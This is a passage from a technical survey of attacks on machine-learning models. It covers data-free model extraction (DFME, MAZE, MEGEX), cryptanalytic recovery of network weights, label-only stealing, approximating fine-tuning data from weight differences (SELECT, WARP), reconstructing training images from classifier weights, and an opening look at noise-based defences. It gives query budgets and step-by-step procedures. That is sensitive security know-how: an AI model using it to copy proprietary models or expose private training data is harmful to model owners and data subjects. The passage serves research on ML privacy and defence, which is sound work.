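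With 3,072 input values, an estimate from a single direction is very poor. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is typically about 0.02, and using ten directions raises that only to about 0.06. A small enough step along the estimate still increases the output, because if the output falls along $u$, the slope is negative and the formula reverses $u$.

### Copying a model without any data

Estimated gradients are most useful to an attacker who has no suitable inputs to send. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME; Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) introduced similar attacks for this case at about the same time.

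Truong and colleagues first measured how much the choice of inputs matters. Their target classified CIFAR-10 images with 95.5% accuracy. A copy trained on the target's outputs for CIFAR-100 images reached 93.5%, but copies trained on its outputs for SVHN's house numbers and MNIST's handwritten digits reached at most 66.6% and 37.2%. A target trained on SVHN was much easier to copy, and even a copy trained on its outputs for random noise exceeded 84% accuracy.

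Both attacks use a generator to turn random numbers into the missing images. In DFME, the attack goes like this:

1. The generator produces a batch of images.
2. The attacker sends them to the target, runs the copy on them as well, and measures how much the two sets of predictions disagree.
3. The attacker queries the target again on slightly altered images, estimates how the disagreement changes with the pixels, and adjusts the generator to increase it.
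4. The generator produces fresh images. The attacker queries the target once for each and trains the copy to reduce the disagreement.
5. The attacker repeats all this until the query budget runs out.

With $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the copy, $G$ for the generator and $z$ for its random numbers, the two opposing goals are:

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[L\big(f(G(z)),\ \hat f(G(z))\big)\big]$$

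The attacker uses the estimated gradient only in step 3. Suppose the target is the linear model with weights (1, 2), the copy has weights (1, 1), and the generator has produced the input (3, 1). The target outputs 5 and the copy outputs 4, so they disagree by 1. To train the copy, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with the copy's weights. It falls by 3 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. Both numbers come from the input, so the attacker needs only the output of 5 from the target.

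To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with the input. This gradient is the target's input gradient minus the copy's, (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (0, 1), so the generator should raise the second value. The attacker can calculate the copy's gradient but has to estimate the target's.

MAZE and DFME therefore fit the copy to the target's outputs, rather than minimising a distance between gradients. They use estimated gradients to find inputs on which the copy's outputs still differ from the target's.

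The generator can have millions of parameters, and estimating a gradient for each would take far too many queries. The attackers instead estimate the gradient only with respect to the image. Because they own the generator, they can then backpropagate from the image to its parameters without querying the target.

### What the estimates cost and what they buy

DFME uses batches of 256 images, one random direction per estimate, and five updates of the copy for each update of the generator. One round therefore takes 256 · (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries, so a budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,000 rounds. With full finite differences, a round would take nearly 788,000 queries, and the same budget would allow only 25 rounds. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, a single generator update with this method would exceed the budget.

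The table gives percentage accuracies from experiments by Truong and colleagues, who used a 34-layer ResNet as the target and an 18-layer ResNet as the copy. The MAZE results come from their reconstruction of that attack.

| Target's dataset | Query budget | Target | DFME | DFME with MAZE's loss | MAZE, as reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5 | 88.1 | 76.7 | 45.6 |
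| SVHN | 2 million | 96.2 | 95.2 | 84.7 | 91.1 |

Random noise already gave a copy with 84% accuracy on SVHN, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 30 million queries raised DFME's accuracy to 89.9%.

That is almost exactly the 89.85% that *MAZE* reports for its own attack with 30 million queries, which is hard to reconcile with the 45.6% in the table. Truong and colleagues say they could not reproduce the published result and that Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which attack is better.

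The choice of loss made a big difference to DFME. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. As the copy improves, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image shrinks, and the generator gets hardly any signal. DFME adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits. The service returns only probabilities, but the attacker can take their logarithms and subtract the average, which recovers the logits up to a constant. In the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the true logits averaged almost exactly zero, so the constant didn't matter. Using the logarithms without subtracting the average lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.2%.

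Estimating gradients more accurately took more queries than it saved. With one or three random directions, the copy reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries. With ten directions it needed 20 million, because 69% of the queries went into training the generator. When Truong and colleagues reversed the one-direction estimate at random half the time, the copy never got past 20% accuracy. A generator can evidently learn from extremely noisy gradients, as long as they tend to point in the right direction.

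Real attackers would need more queries than these budgets suggest, because Truong and colleagues don't count the queries used to tune the attack, and they say that accuracy can be sensitive to the settings. At $1 per 1,000 queries, for example, one run on CIFAR-10 would cost $20,000. Truong and colleagues say on their project page that the attack is a bigger threat to models that run on customers' own devices, where queries are usually free and unlimited.

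### Replacing the estimate with an exact gradient

In *MEGEX*, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) assume that the service also explains its predictions by returning the raw gradient of every class probability with respect to every pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is ten maps (30,720 numbers in total) instead of the usual one.

The attacker uses these gradients in step 3 of DFME and no longer has to query altered images. The rest of the attack stays the same, so the copy still learns only from predictions. Each generator update takes one query per image instead of two. A round of MEGEX therefore takes six batches of queries, compared with seven for DFME and sixteen for MAZE, which uses ten random directions.

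Counting queries per round understates the benefit, because each generator update is also much better. The table gives each attack's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five runs.

| Output queries | MEGEX | DFME, as rerun by Miura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

Miura and colleagues built on Truong and colleagues' published DFME code but got a worse result from it than the 88.1% Truong and colleagues had reported. MEGEX beat even the reported figure with half the queries.

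In a few runs the copy didn't learn at all. Miura and colleagues restarted any run that was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, so the averages leave out these failed runs, whose queries an attacker would also have to pay for.

Exact gradients didn't always help. On SVHN, MEGEX and DFME both reached 92.5%. On CIFAR-10 with the Kullback–Leibler loss, both stopped at 72.1%, probably because the gradient, even when exact, became too small for the generator to learn from.

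Miura and colleagues mention that Google Cloud offered gradient-based explanations at the time, but they attacked only their own models. They also left processed maps such as SmoothGrad for later work.

### The survey's formula for estimated gradients

Zhao and colleagues' formula for this family of attacks describes something different. In terms of the copy's parameters $\theta'$, it is:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(\hat f(x),\ f(x)) + \lambda\, R\big(\hat\nabla L(f, x),\ \hat\nabla L(\hat f, x)\big)\big]$$

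The first term fits the copy to the target's outputs. The second, $R$, compares the estimated gradients of the two models. Zhao and colleagues give MAZE as their main example, but neither MAZE nor DFME uses the second term when training the copy. The formula also omits the generator that both attacks train. Their separate formula for data-free attacks includes a generator, but one that is trained to reduce the disagreement between the models, whereas MAZE and DFME train theirs to increase it.

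An attacker could build the attack that the formula describes, but the estimates contain no information that the outputs don't. If the copy gives the same outputs as the target at $x$ and at $x + \varepsilon u$, its estimated slope between those points is also the same. The second term could still change how the copy learns, because dividing by a small $\varepsilon$ magnifies small errors. With a step of 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the difference between two outputs becomes an error of 1 in the slope.

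Their version of the random-direction formula also omits the factor $d$, which makes the estimate for a 32 by 32 colour image 3,072 times too short on average. This may not matter much in practice, because DFME trains its generator with Adam, which is largely unaffected by the overall scale of a gradient.

### Solving for the weights

Finite differences can also recover a network's weights without training a copy. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, with pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off. Milli and colleagues' exact algorithm finds these boundaries with gradient queries, and Jagielski and colleagues find them with output queries.

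An attacker can search the earlier network $f(x) = 2\max(x_1, 0) - 5\max(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2, 0)$ for a boundary along the line $x_2 = 1$, between $x_1 = -3$ and $x_1 = -0.5$. At the left end the output is 0, and a second query close by gives a slope of 0. At the right end the output is −2.5 and the slope is −3. If there is only one boundary, it must lie where the lines with these values and slopes cross, at $x_1 = -4/3$. The attacker queries that point, gets 0 as predicted, and accepts it. A different output would have meant more than one boundary, and the attacker would have split the interval and tried again.

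This takes five queries, whereas binary search gains only one bit of precision per step. The check can accept a wrong point, but Jagielski and colleagues consider this unlikely.

The attacker then measures the slope along each input on both sides of the boundary. The slope changes by 3 along $x_1$ and by 4 along $x_2$, so the neuron's incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 4, up to their signs. To compare the signs, the attacker increases both inputs at the same rate. The slope then changes by 7, so the weights have the same sign. If they had opposite signs, it would change by 1.

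As with exact gradients, the attacker can use a few more queries to find which side of the boundary the neuron is active on. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate the hidden neurons' outputs for any input and solve linear equations to find the last layer.

Jagielski and colleagues tested this on MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer:

| Parameters | Output queries | Fidelity on test images |
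|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | about 150,000 | 100% |
| 25,000 | about 300,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | about 600,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | about 1.2 million | 99.98% |

The attack takes about 12 queries per parameter at every network size. With gradient queries, the query count grows only with the number of neurons, apart from a logarithmic factor. Jagielski and colleagues used 140,000 queries to train an approximate copy of a large ImageNet classifier, about as many as the attack needed to recover the smallest network in the table.

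The attack achieves far higher fidelity than training a copy did, but it needs the raw logits as 64-bit numbers. About one in 10,000 of its gradient estimates is also wrong. A single bad weight would do little harm by itself, but it also corrupts the neuron's bias, which affects every input.

### Going deeper

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extends the attack to deeper networks. It treats the weights like a cipher's secret key and the queries like messages that a codebreaker chooses to have encrypted. The attack recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate the second layer's inputs, recovers the second layer, and continues through the network in the same way.

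The first difficulty is that a boundary could belong to any layer. The attacker runs the first-layer calculation at every boundary point and keeps the weights that repeat up to scale. A first-layer neuron has a flat boundary, so two points on it give the same weights up to scale. A deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever an earlier neuron switches, so two points on it usually give unrelated weights.

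In deeper layers, about half of the incoming values are zero at any one point, and the attacker can't measure a weight that multiplies zero. Each boundary point therefore gives only some of a neuron's weights. The attacker combines the partial sets from several points, using the weights that appear in more than one set to put them all on the same scale.

Errors also grow from layer to layer. Finite differences recover the first layer's weights to about one part in a million. In the second layer the error is about 100 times larger, which can make the third layer impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues fix this by using the rough copy to predict where a neuron's boundary lies, searching nearby for the exact boundary, and recalculating the weights from the corrected points.

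Finding which side each neuron is active on is harder. Shortcuts exist when layers get narrower towards the output, but otherwise the 2020 attack tries every combination of sides. Testing each combination needs no extra queries, but a layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

The table shows some of the networks that Carlini and colleagues recovered. The error is the largest difference they report between the outputs of the target and the copy on any valid input.

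| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Output queries | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | about 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 20, 20 | 420 | about 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | about 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

On the first of these networks, Jagielski and colleagues' attack used fewer queries, about 1.2 million, but its worst-case error was about 34. An extracted network can evidently agree with the original on nearly all test image labels and still have very large errors on other inputs.

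The deeper networks are tiny compared with the ResNets that DFME copies approximately. The attacker also has to know the architecture, be able to send any input, and receive the full output in 64-bit precision. Carlini and colleagues think most of these assumptions could be relaxed, but the attack would still need ReLUs or similar piecewise linear activation functions. This requirement excludes BERT, for instance, which uses a smooth activation function.

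### When the service returns only labels or text

A small change in the input almost always leaves a classifier's label unchanged. If the probability for "cat" rises from 90% to 90.1%, the label is still "cat", so a finite difference of labels gives a slope of zero. Near a boundary between classes, the difference shows only that the label has flipped.

When a service returns only a label, the attacker can still look for the places where the label flips. Suppose the service answers "yes" when $x_1 + 2x_2$ is above 3. Along the line $x_2 = 0$ the answer changes at $x_1 = 3$, and along $x_1 = 0$ it changes at $x_2 = 1.5$, so the attacker can conclude that the second weight is twice the first. Each query halves the interval that contains the flip, so locating it to one part in a million takes about 20 queries. The attacker cannot recover the scale of the weights, because doubling the weights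 and the threshold leaves every label unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues list an earlier attack by Lowd and Meek that recovers linear models from labels alone.

For deep image classifiers, *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* presents DFMS-HL, which also trains a generator and a copy together. The attacker uses the copy's gradient instead of estimating the target's. This is a poor approximation at first, but it improves as the copy does. To save queries, the attacker can also use unrelated pictures, or even computer-drawn shapes on a plain background, to make the generator's images look less like noise.

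Text input is also discrete, so an attacker can't change it slightly to measure a slope, even if the service returns the probability of each token. The remaining option is to collect the target's replies to many prompts and train a copy to produce similar ones. The attacker computes the copy's gradients but never sees or estimates the target's. This can still be effective. Zhao and colleagues cite research that achieved performance similar to that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, with minimal resources.

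## Can a model's weights stand in for its gradients?

Some companies publish a language model's weights but keep its training data secret. Outsiders don't see the gradients that trained the model, but training adds those gradients up in the weights. Many released models are also fine-tuned versions of a public "base" model, meaning the company trained it further on a smaller dataset. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. An attacker can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and treat the difference as a kind of gradient.

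### What the weight difference keeps and loses

Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient at each step, so after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, B_t)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the base model, $\theta_T$ is the fine-tuned model, and $B_t$ is the batch of examples in step $t$.

The earlier linear model started with weights (1, 2). Its gradient on the example with input (3, 1) and correct answer 3 was (6, 2), and one step moved the weights to (0.7, 1.9). The gradient on the same example is now (3, 1), and a second step moves the weights to (0.55, 1.85). Over both steps, the weights have changed by (−0.45, −0.15). Dividing this change by −0.05 gives (9, 3), the sum of the two gradients. The attacker can't tell how many steps there were, but (9, 3) is still a multiple of the private input.

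Suppose the second step used a different example, with input (1, 2) and correct answer 6.5. The model outputs 4.5, so the error is −2 and the gradient is (−2, −4). The two steps' gradients now sum to (4, −2), which isn't a multiple of either input. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples mixes their gradients as thoroughly as a very large batch would. As with FedAvg, most of the gradients also depend on intermediate weights that the attacker never sees.

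An adaptive optimiser distorts the sum further. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so on the first step every parameter moves by the full learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.05, a gradient of (6, 2) changes the weights by (−0.05, −0.05), and the attacker loses the 3-to-1 ratio that revealed the input. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a change unrelated to the data.

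### Choosing documents with SELECT

Ideally, an attacker would look for a dataset that turns the base model into the fine-tuned one. This would mean training a model on every dataset the attacker wants to test, and text can't be adjusted smoothly in any case. Morris and colleagues' attack, SELECT, instead picks documents from a public collection. It assumes that the attacker has both sets of weights and knows which optimiser the company used and for how many steps. The attack goes like this:

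1. Collect candidate documents. If the target is a classifier, use the fine-tuned model to label each one.
2. Create artificial checkpoints by mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions. These stand in for the intermediate weights, although real training doesn't follow a straight line.
3. Compute each document's gradient at each checkpoint, but only for the last layer, which saves a lot of computation.
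4. Shorten each gradient to 4,096 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the inner products between gradients.
5. Choose documents one at a time, so that a training step on all of them together would move the weights towards the fine-tuned model.

Morris and colleagues print the score in step 5 as the inner product of the gradient and the weight difference, without a minus sign. In the first example above, one step changed the weights by (−0.3, −0.1), and the inner product of that change with the gradient (6, 2) is −2, so the true example would get a negative score. The attacker should use the negative gradient, which gives +2. The missing sign is presumably a slip in the notation, because the printed score would favor documents that push the model the wrong way.

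It is also unclear from the printed score why the attacker should choose documents one at a time. Suppose the weight difference points along (1, 1), two near-identical documents each have a negative gradient of (4, 2), and a third has (1, 3). Their inner products with (1, 1) are 6, 6 and 4, so the duplicates score highest. But the duplicates' negative gradients add up to (8, 4), which points in a slightly different direction from the weight difference, while those of one duplicate and the third document add up to (5, 5), which points in exactly the same direction.

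To choose the second pair, the attacker has to compare the direction of the running total with that of the weight difference. The plain sum of inner products, as printed, is always larger for the duplicates. Morris and colleagues report such different results for the two methods that their code must do something other than maximise this sum.

### How good the substitute data are

In the classification tests, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, an older language model with 355 million parameters, on 10,000 examples. The tests used AG News, which has four news topics, DBPedia, which has 14 categories of encyclopedia entries, and IMDB, which has positive and negative film reviews. The attacker chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them.

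The score for two small Llama models, trained to predict web text, is perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Training data | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB | Llama-3.2-3B perplexity | Llama-3.2-1B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% | 3.31 | 4.15 |
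| Best individual gradient scores | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 9.93 | 20.97 |
| Documents with the lowest perplexity | 63.0% | 53.0% | 54.4% | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% | 2.30 | 2.61 |
| True data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 2.01 | 2.15 |

SELECT beats random selection every time. It closes about 64% of the gap to the true data on AG News, 41% on DBPedia and 78% on the larger Llama model. Choosing the documents with the best individual scores works worse than choosing at random, probably because those documents are too similar to each other.

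Much of the accuracy on AG News comes from the labels. Training on random Wikipedia passages labeled by the fine-tuned model gives 65.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among the four topics. This is ordinary model extraction from outputs, and using the gradients adds about 14 points.

On the smaller Llama model, choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity works almost as well as SELECT and requires neither gradients nor a weight difference. On the larger model, SELECT is clearly better. All the methods also benefited from a validation set, which Morris and colleagues used to pick the best version of each retrained model and which a real attacker might not have.

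As expected, training the target with Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent weakens the signal, but most of it remains. In a separate test with Llama-1B, SELECT reached a perplexity of 1.97 with stochastic gradient descent, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with AdamW, compared with 3.42 for random selection.

The collection of candidates matters more. In one comparison on AG News, Wikipedia passages gave 79.2% accuracy, compared with 36.3% for Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. An attacker who doesn't know what data the target was trained on could easily pick a poor collection.

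### Is a useful substitute recovered data?

Morris and colleagues also measured how similar the selected text was to the true text. They converted each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far one collection would have to move to become the other. With the larger Llama model, this distance was 1.331 for random selection and 1.329 for SELECT. In a separate test, they gradually replaced selected documents with true ones, and the distance fell to 0.685. If that scale applies to the Llama test, SELECT closed about 0.3% of the gap between random text and the true data.

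They suggest that the candidates were already very similar to the true data. That may be part of the reason, but a distance of 1.33 leaves plenty of room for improvement. (The paper is also inconsistent about this test. One passage has the target learning from web pages while the attacker chooses from Wikipedia, and another has it the other way round.)

On AG News the distance fell a little more, from 1.11 to 1.07. Choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity reduced it to 1.06, but the model trained on them was 17 percentage points less accurate than SELECT's. Text that is closer to the original can evidently be worse for training.

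Whether this counts as recovery depends on what the attacker wants. SELECT can only return documents already in the attacker's collection. If the fine-tuning data were patient records, it would return public documents with a similar effect on training, and no patient would be exposed. The owner of an expensive dataset has more reason to worry, because a competitor who already has the fine-tuned model could use the substitute data to train a different one. Morris and colleagues call this "data approximation", which is fair, since "recovered data" would be too strong for these results.

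SELECT might still identify true documents that have leaked into a public collection. When Morris and colleagues mixed the true data into the candidates, accuracy and similarity both improved as the true data's share rose from about 10% to 90%. However, a random selection would also contain more true documents as their share rose. They don't report how often SELECT picks a true document over a false one, which would be a better test.

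### Reconstructing images from one classifier

Attackers can adjust images smoothly, so they don't have to choose from a list. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) recovered training images from a classifier's final weights, without a base model's weights to subtract.

Their attack relies on what happens when training continues long after a classifier gets every example right. Under the logistic loss, an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it. Late in training, the pull comes almost entirely from the examples about which the classifier is least confident, which are said to lie on the margin. The weights also keep growing, so their starting values matter less and less. For certain networks, earlier theorems show that the weights settle into a direction that satisfies

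$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta f(\theta, x_i)$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is the label (1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ is a nonnegative coefficient that is zero for examples off the margin. The gradients are of the output rather than the loss, so they don't vanish when the classifier fits its examples perfectly.

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. Suppose the training data are (1, 0) with label 1, (0, −1) with label −1, and (3, 2) with label 1. The weights settle in the direction of (1, 1), which is 1·(1, 0) − 1·(0, −1). The third example has an output of 5, well above the margin of 1, so it contributes nothing to this sum and no attack based on the equation can recover it.

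To run the attack, Haim and colleagues start with random candidate images, at least twice as many as there are training images. They adjust the images and the values of $\lambda$ together to reduce the squared Euclidean distance between the two sides of the equation. They also penalise negative $\lambda$ and pixel values outside the valid range. For their CIFAR-10 network, the equation has about 4.1 million entries, and 500 training images have about 1.5 million pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns.

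The conditions were very favourable:

- The network had three fully connected layers, with 1,000 neurons in each of the two hidden layers and biases only in the first.
- It learned to separate two classes, such as animals and vehicles, from 500 images.
- Training took a million passes through the data, with every image in every step.
- The first layer started from unusually small weights, which made the reconstructions much better.

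Haim and colleagues recovered close but somewhat noisy copies of dozens of training images. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of images on the margin. The attack also worked well on a network with biases in every hidden layer, but it was harder on convolutional networks and less successful with larger training sets. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on only 77.6% of test images, which is too low for deployment.

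They found the best reconstructions by comparing the candidates with the true training images, which an attacker doesn't have. Many candidates end up as noise that an attacker can easily discard, but a convincing false image is harder to rule out. In *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024), Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues started the search from realistic images that weren't in the training set, and it quickly settled on results that didn't resemble the training data. They argue that uncertainty about which reconstructions are real preserves some privacy.

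Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues extended the attack to more than two classes and to other losses in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023). But all attacks of this kind remain limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks, according to *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the same equation to test whether a given example was in the training data.

### Could other images explain the same weights?

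Haim and colleagues said they didn't know why their search found real training images, since nothing guarantees a unique solution. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that for two-layer ReLU networks, the solution isn't unique unless the attacker has prior knowledge of the data.

The proof relies on merging and splitting examples. If two inputs have the same label and activate the same neurons, the gradient changes linearly between them. Inputs of (2, 0) and (0, 2), each with $\lambda = 1$, then contribute the same weighted gradient as a single input of (1, 1) with $\lambda = 2$. The attacker can't tell whether the training set contained the two originals or their average. One real example can also split into two false ones on either side of it.

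The false examples can be very far from the real ones. In MNIST, the corner pixels are nearly always black, which is a value of zero. If a pixel is zero in every training image, a fully trained network of this kind doesn't use it. One false image could have 1,000 in that pixel and another −1,000, and the equation would still hold. Refael and colleagues show that such solutions exist at any distance from the real examples whenever the training data don't span the input space.

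An attacker who knows that pixels lie between 0 and 1 would reject both images. Haim and colleagues used this range both in the penalty and in choosing where to start, so the theorem doesn't contradict their results. When Refael and colleagues removed this knowledge by shifting every training pixel by 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images. With a shift of 5 it failed completely. Many of the false images looked like averages of several real ones, as expected from the merging argument.

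Their other experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere and started the attack from spheres of different radii. The reconstructions got worse as the starting radius got further from the true one, even though every run finished with a loss between 330 and 332. An exact solution would have a loss of zero, so these runs may have got stuck instead of finding the alternative solutions that the theorem describes.

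Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks that had trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues argue that longer training makes the attack less reliable because it leaves more room for false solutions. Both could be right, since the first result applies to an attacker with a prior and the second to an attacker without one.

Whether the weights determine a unique set of training examples also depends on the activation function. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that raise each neuron's input to a fixed power. With a power of 1, the weights determine only a weighted sum of the training examples, and with a power of 2, only a table of how the input values vary together. With a power of 3 or more, they can determine every example on the margin.

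The merged inputs above show why. For a neuron with incoming weights (1, 0), the gradient with respect to its outgoing weight is the first input value raised to that power. With a power of 1, the two original inputs contribute 2 + 0 = 2, and their average also contributes 2·1 = 2. With a power of 3, the originals contribute 8 and the average still contributes 2, so the attacker can distinguish the originals from their average.

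Shen and colleagues describe the networks in their theorem as moderately wide. But with a power of 3, the theorem requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons for inputs with $d$ values, which is 307,720 for an MNIST image. Haim and colleagues' networks had 1,000 neurons per hidden layer. The theorem also assumes that every example has length 1. This is a strong prior because the average of two different points on a sphere always lies inside the sphere, so knowing the length rules out merging even in a ReLU network.

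### Using the starting weights as well

An attacker who subtracts the starting weights from the trained weights can target networks whose weights haven't grown enough to make the starting values irrelevant. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) search for images whose output gradients have a weighted sum equal to this difference.

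They prove that this works for a two-layer network in which only the second layer trains. The gradient of the output with respect to the second layer's weights doesn't depend on those weights, so it stays the same throughout training. The weight difference is then an exact weighted sum of gradients that the attacker can compute. If the network is wide enough, the best solution contains a close match for every training example, with high probability. They assume that the search finds the best solution and, like Shen and colleagues, that all the examples have the same known length.

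In ordinary networks, where every layer is trained, the first layer's weight difference is a combination of the training inputs. It therefore reveals a subspace that contains them, much as the gradient of a batch does in Bouros and Liavas's attack. On artificial data, searching only within this subspace roughly halved the network width needed for reconstruction. Tansley and colleagues used the first layer only to find this subspace and the last layer to find the images in it. In wide networks, this gave better results than searching with all the layers and was much faster.

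Width matters because each parameter supplies an equation. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025), Iurada, Bombari and colleagues find that reconstruction starts to succeed when the number of parameters roughly equals the number of training examples times the number of values in each. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, that is 307,200 parameters. For the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs at their standard size, it would be almost 200 billion, far more than any ordinary image classifier has. But reconstructing 100 such photographs used for fine-tuning would need only about 15 million. If the rule holds for large networks, the most exposed data is a small private dataset used to fine-tune a big public model, whose starting weights the attacker also has. Iurada and colleagues recovered images from a vision transformer, but nobody seems to have tested the rule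 on fine-tuning at that scale.

### Estimating the mixture of sources

An attacker may only want to know what kinds of data went into a model. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates each source's share of the data from the base and fine-tuned weights. The method assumes that the attacker knows the possible sources and has labelled examples from each.

WARP begins much like SELECT, with artificial checkpoints between the two models. At each of 15 checkpoints, the attacker measures how far each example's negative gradient points towards the fine-tuned model, this time with the correct sign, and averages the scores by source. A source with a high average probably made up a large share of the training data. The simpler version of WARP converts the averages to shares with a fixed formula. The other version trains a small neural network for this, using models the attacker has fine-tuned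 on known mixtures.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2-small on 40 known mixtures from each of four text datasets. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of a source, so an error of 0.046 means the estimate was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The loss-based baseline classifies examples as training data if the fine-tuned model predicts them much better than the base model does.

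| Method | BERT | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every source | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Baseline that uses losses | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Same, with the real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

With a trained network, WARP has the lowest average error on both models. Going by the table, its error is about 27% lower than the best baseline's on BERT and 26% lower on GPT-2, which is less than the 35% and 30% given in the paper's text. The text also says that the fixed formula beats every baseline, which isn't true for BERT. The baseline that uses losses beats WARP in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

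The artificial checkpoints worked better than the real ones. Huang and colleagues think this is because the artificial path is smooth, while real training is noisy. If they are right, an attacker loses little without the intermediate weights, at least for a question this coarse.

WARP may be less reliable on models that have trained for longer. When GPT-2 trained on AG News for 9, 12 and 18 passes through the data, the errors were 0.130, 0.147 and 0.124 with the trained network, and 0.175, 0.183 and 0.193 with the fixed formula. Assuming equal shares gives an error of 0.179, which is lower than the fixed formula's error at 12 and 18 passes.

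The "sources" in these experiments were the classes within a single dataset, such as the four topics in AG News. WARP hasn't yet been tested on the different problem of telling apart web pages, computer code and scientific papers in a large language model's training data. Companies usually fine-tune such models in several stages with different objectives, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether a straight line between the first and last weights is still a good substitute for the path in between.

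## Which defences make gradient matching fail?

To recover training data, an attacker needs a gradient that is accurate, complete, specific to one client and readable. Each of the main defences takes away one of these. Some come with a mathematical guarantee, while others have only held up against the attacks that researchers happened to try. (Architecture and training mode can also make an attack fail, but these defences leave the model alone and change what the client sends.)

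Protecting a model from being copied is a different problem, because a prediction service has to keep answering its customers. Several defences against copying measure gradient distances and use them to choose answers that will train the copy badly.

### Clipping the gradient and adding noise

The client can distort its gradient before sending it. *ARES* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the client clips the gradient to a maximum length and then adds random noise.

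Clipping alone protects very little. The earlier gradient (6, 2), clipped to a length of 1, becomes about (0.95, 0.32), which is still a multiple of the private input (3, 1). If the client then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, it might send (0.2, 1.1), which no longer has the input's 3-to-1 ratio.

The attacker's objective becomes

$$\min_{x'}\ \big\|\tilde g - \text{clip}(h(x'))\big\|_2^2 + \lambda R(x')$$

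Here $\tilde g$ is the noisy gradient, $h(x')$ is the gradient of the guess $x'$, and $R$ is a prior with weight $\lambda$. The first term is no longer zero at the private input. With a million parameters and noise of standard deviation 0.004, it is about 16 there on average, and it may well be lower at a false input. But a ResNet-18 has about 3,600 parameters for every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, so weak noise can largely average out.

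Differential privacy turns this into a guarantee. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Clipping limits how far one example can move the gradient. Without this limit, no fixed amount of noise could hide the change.

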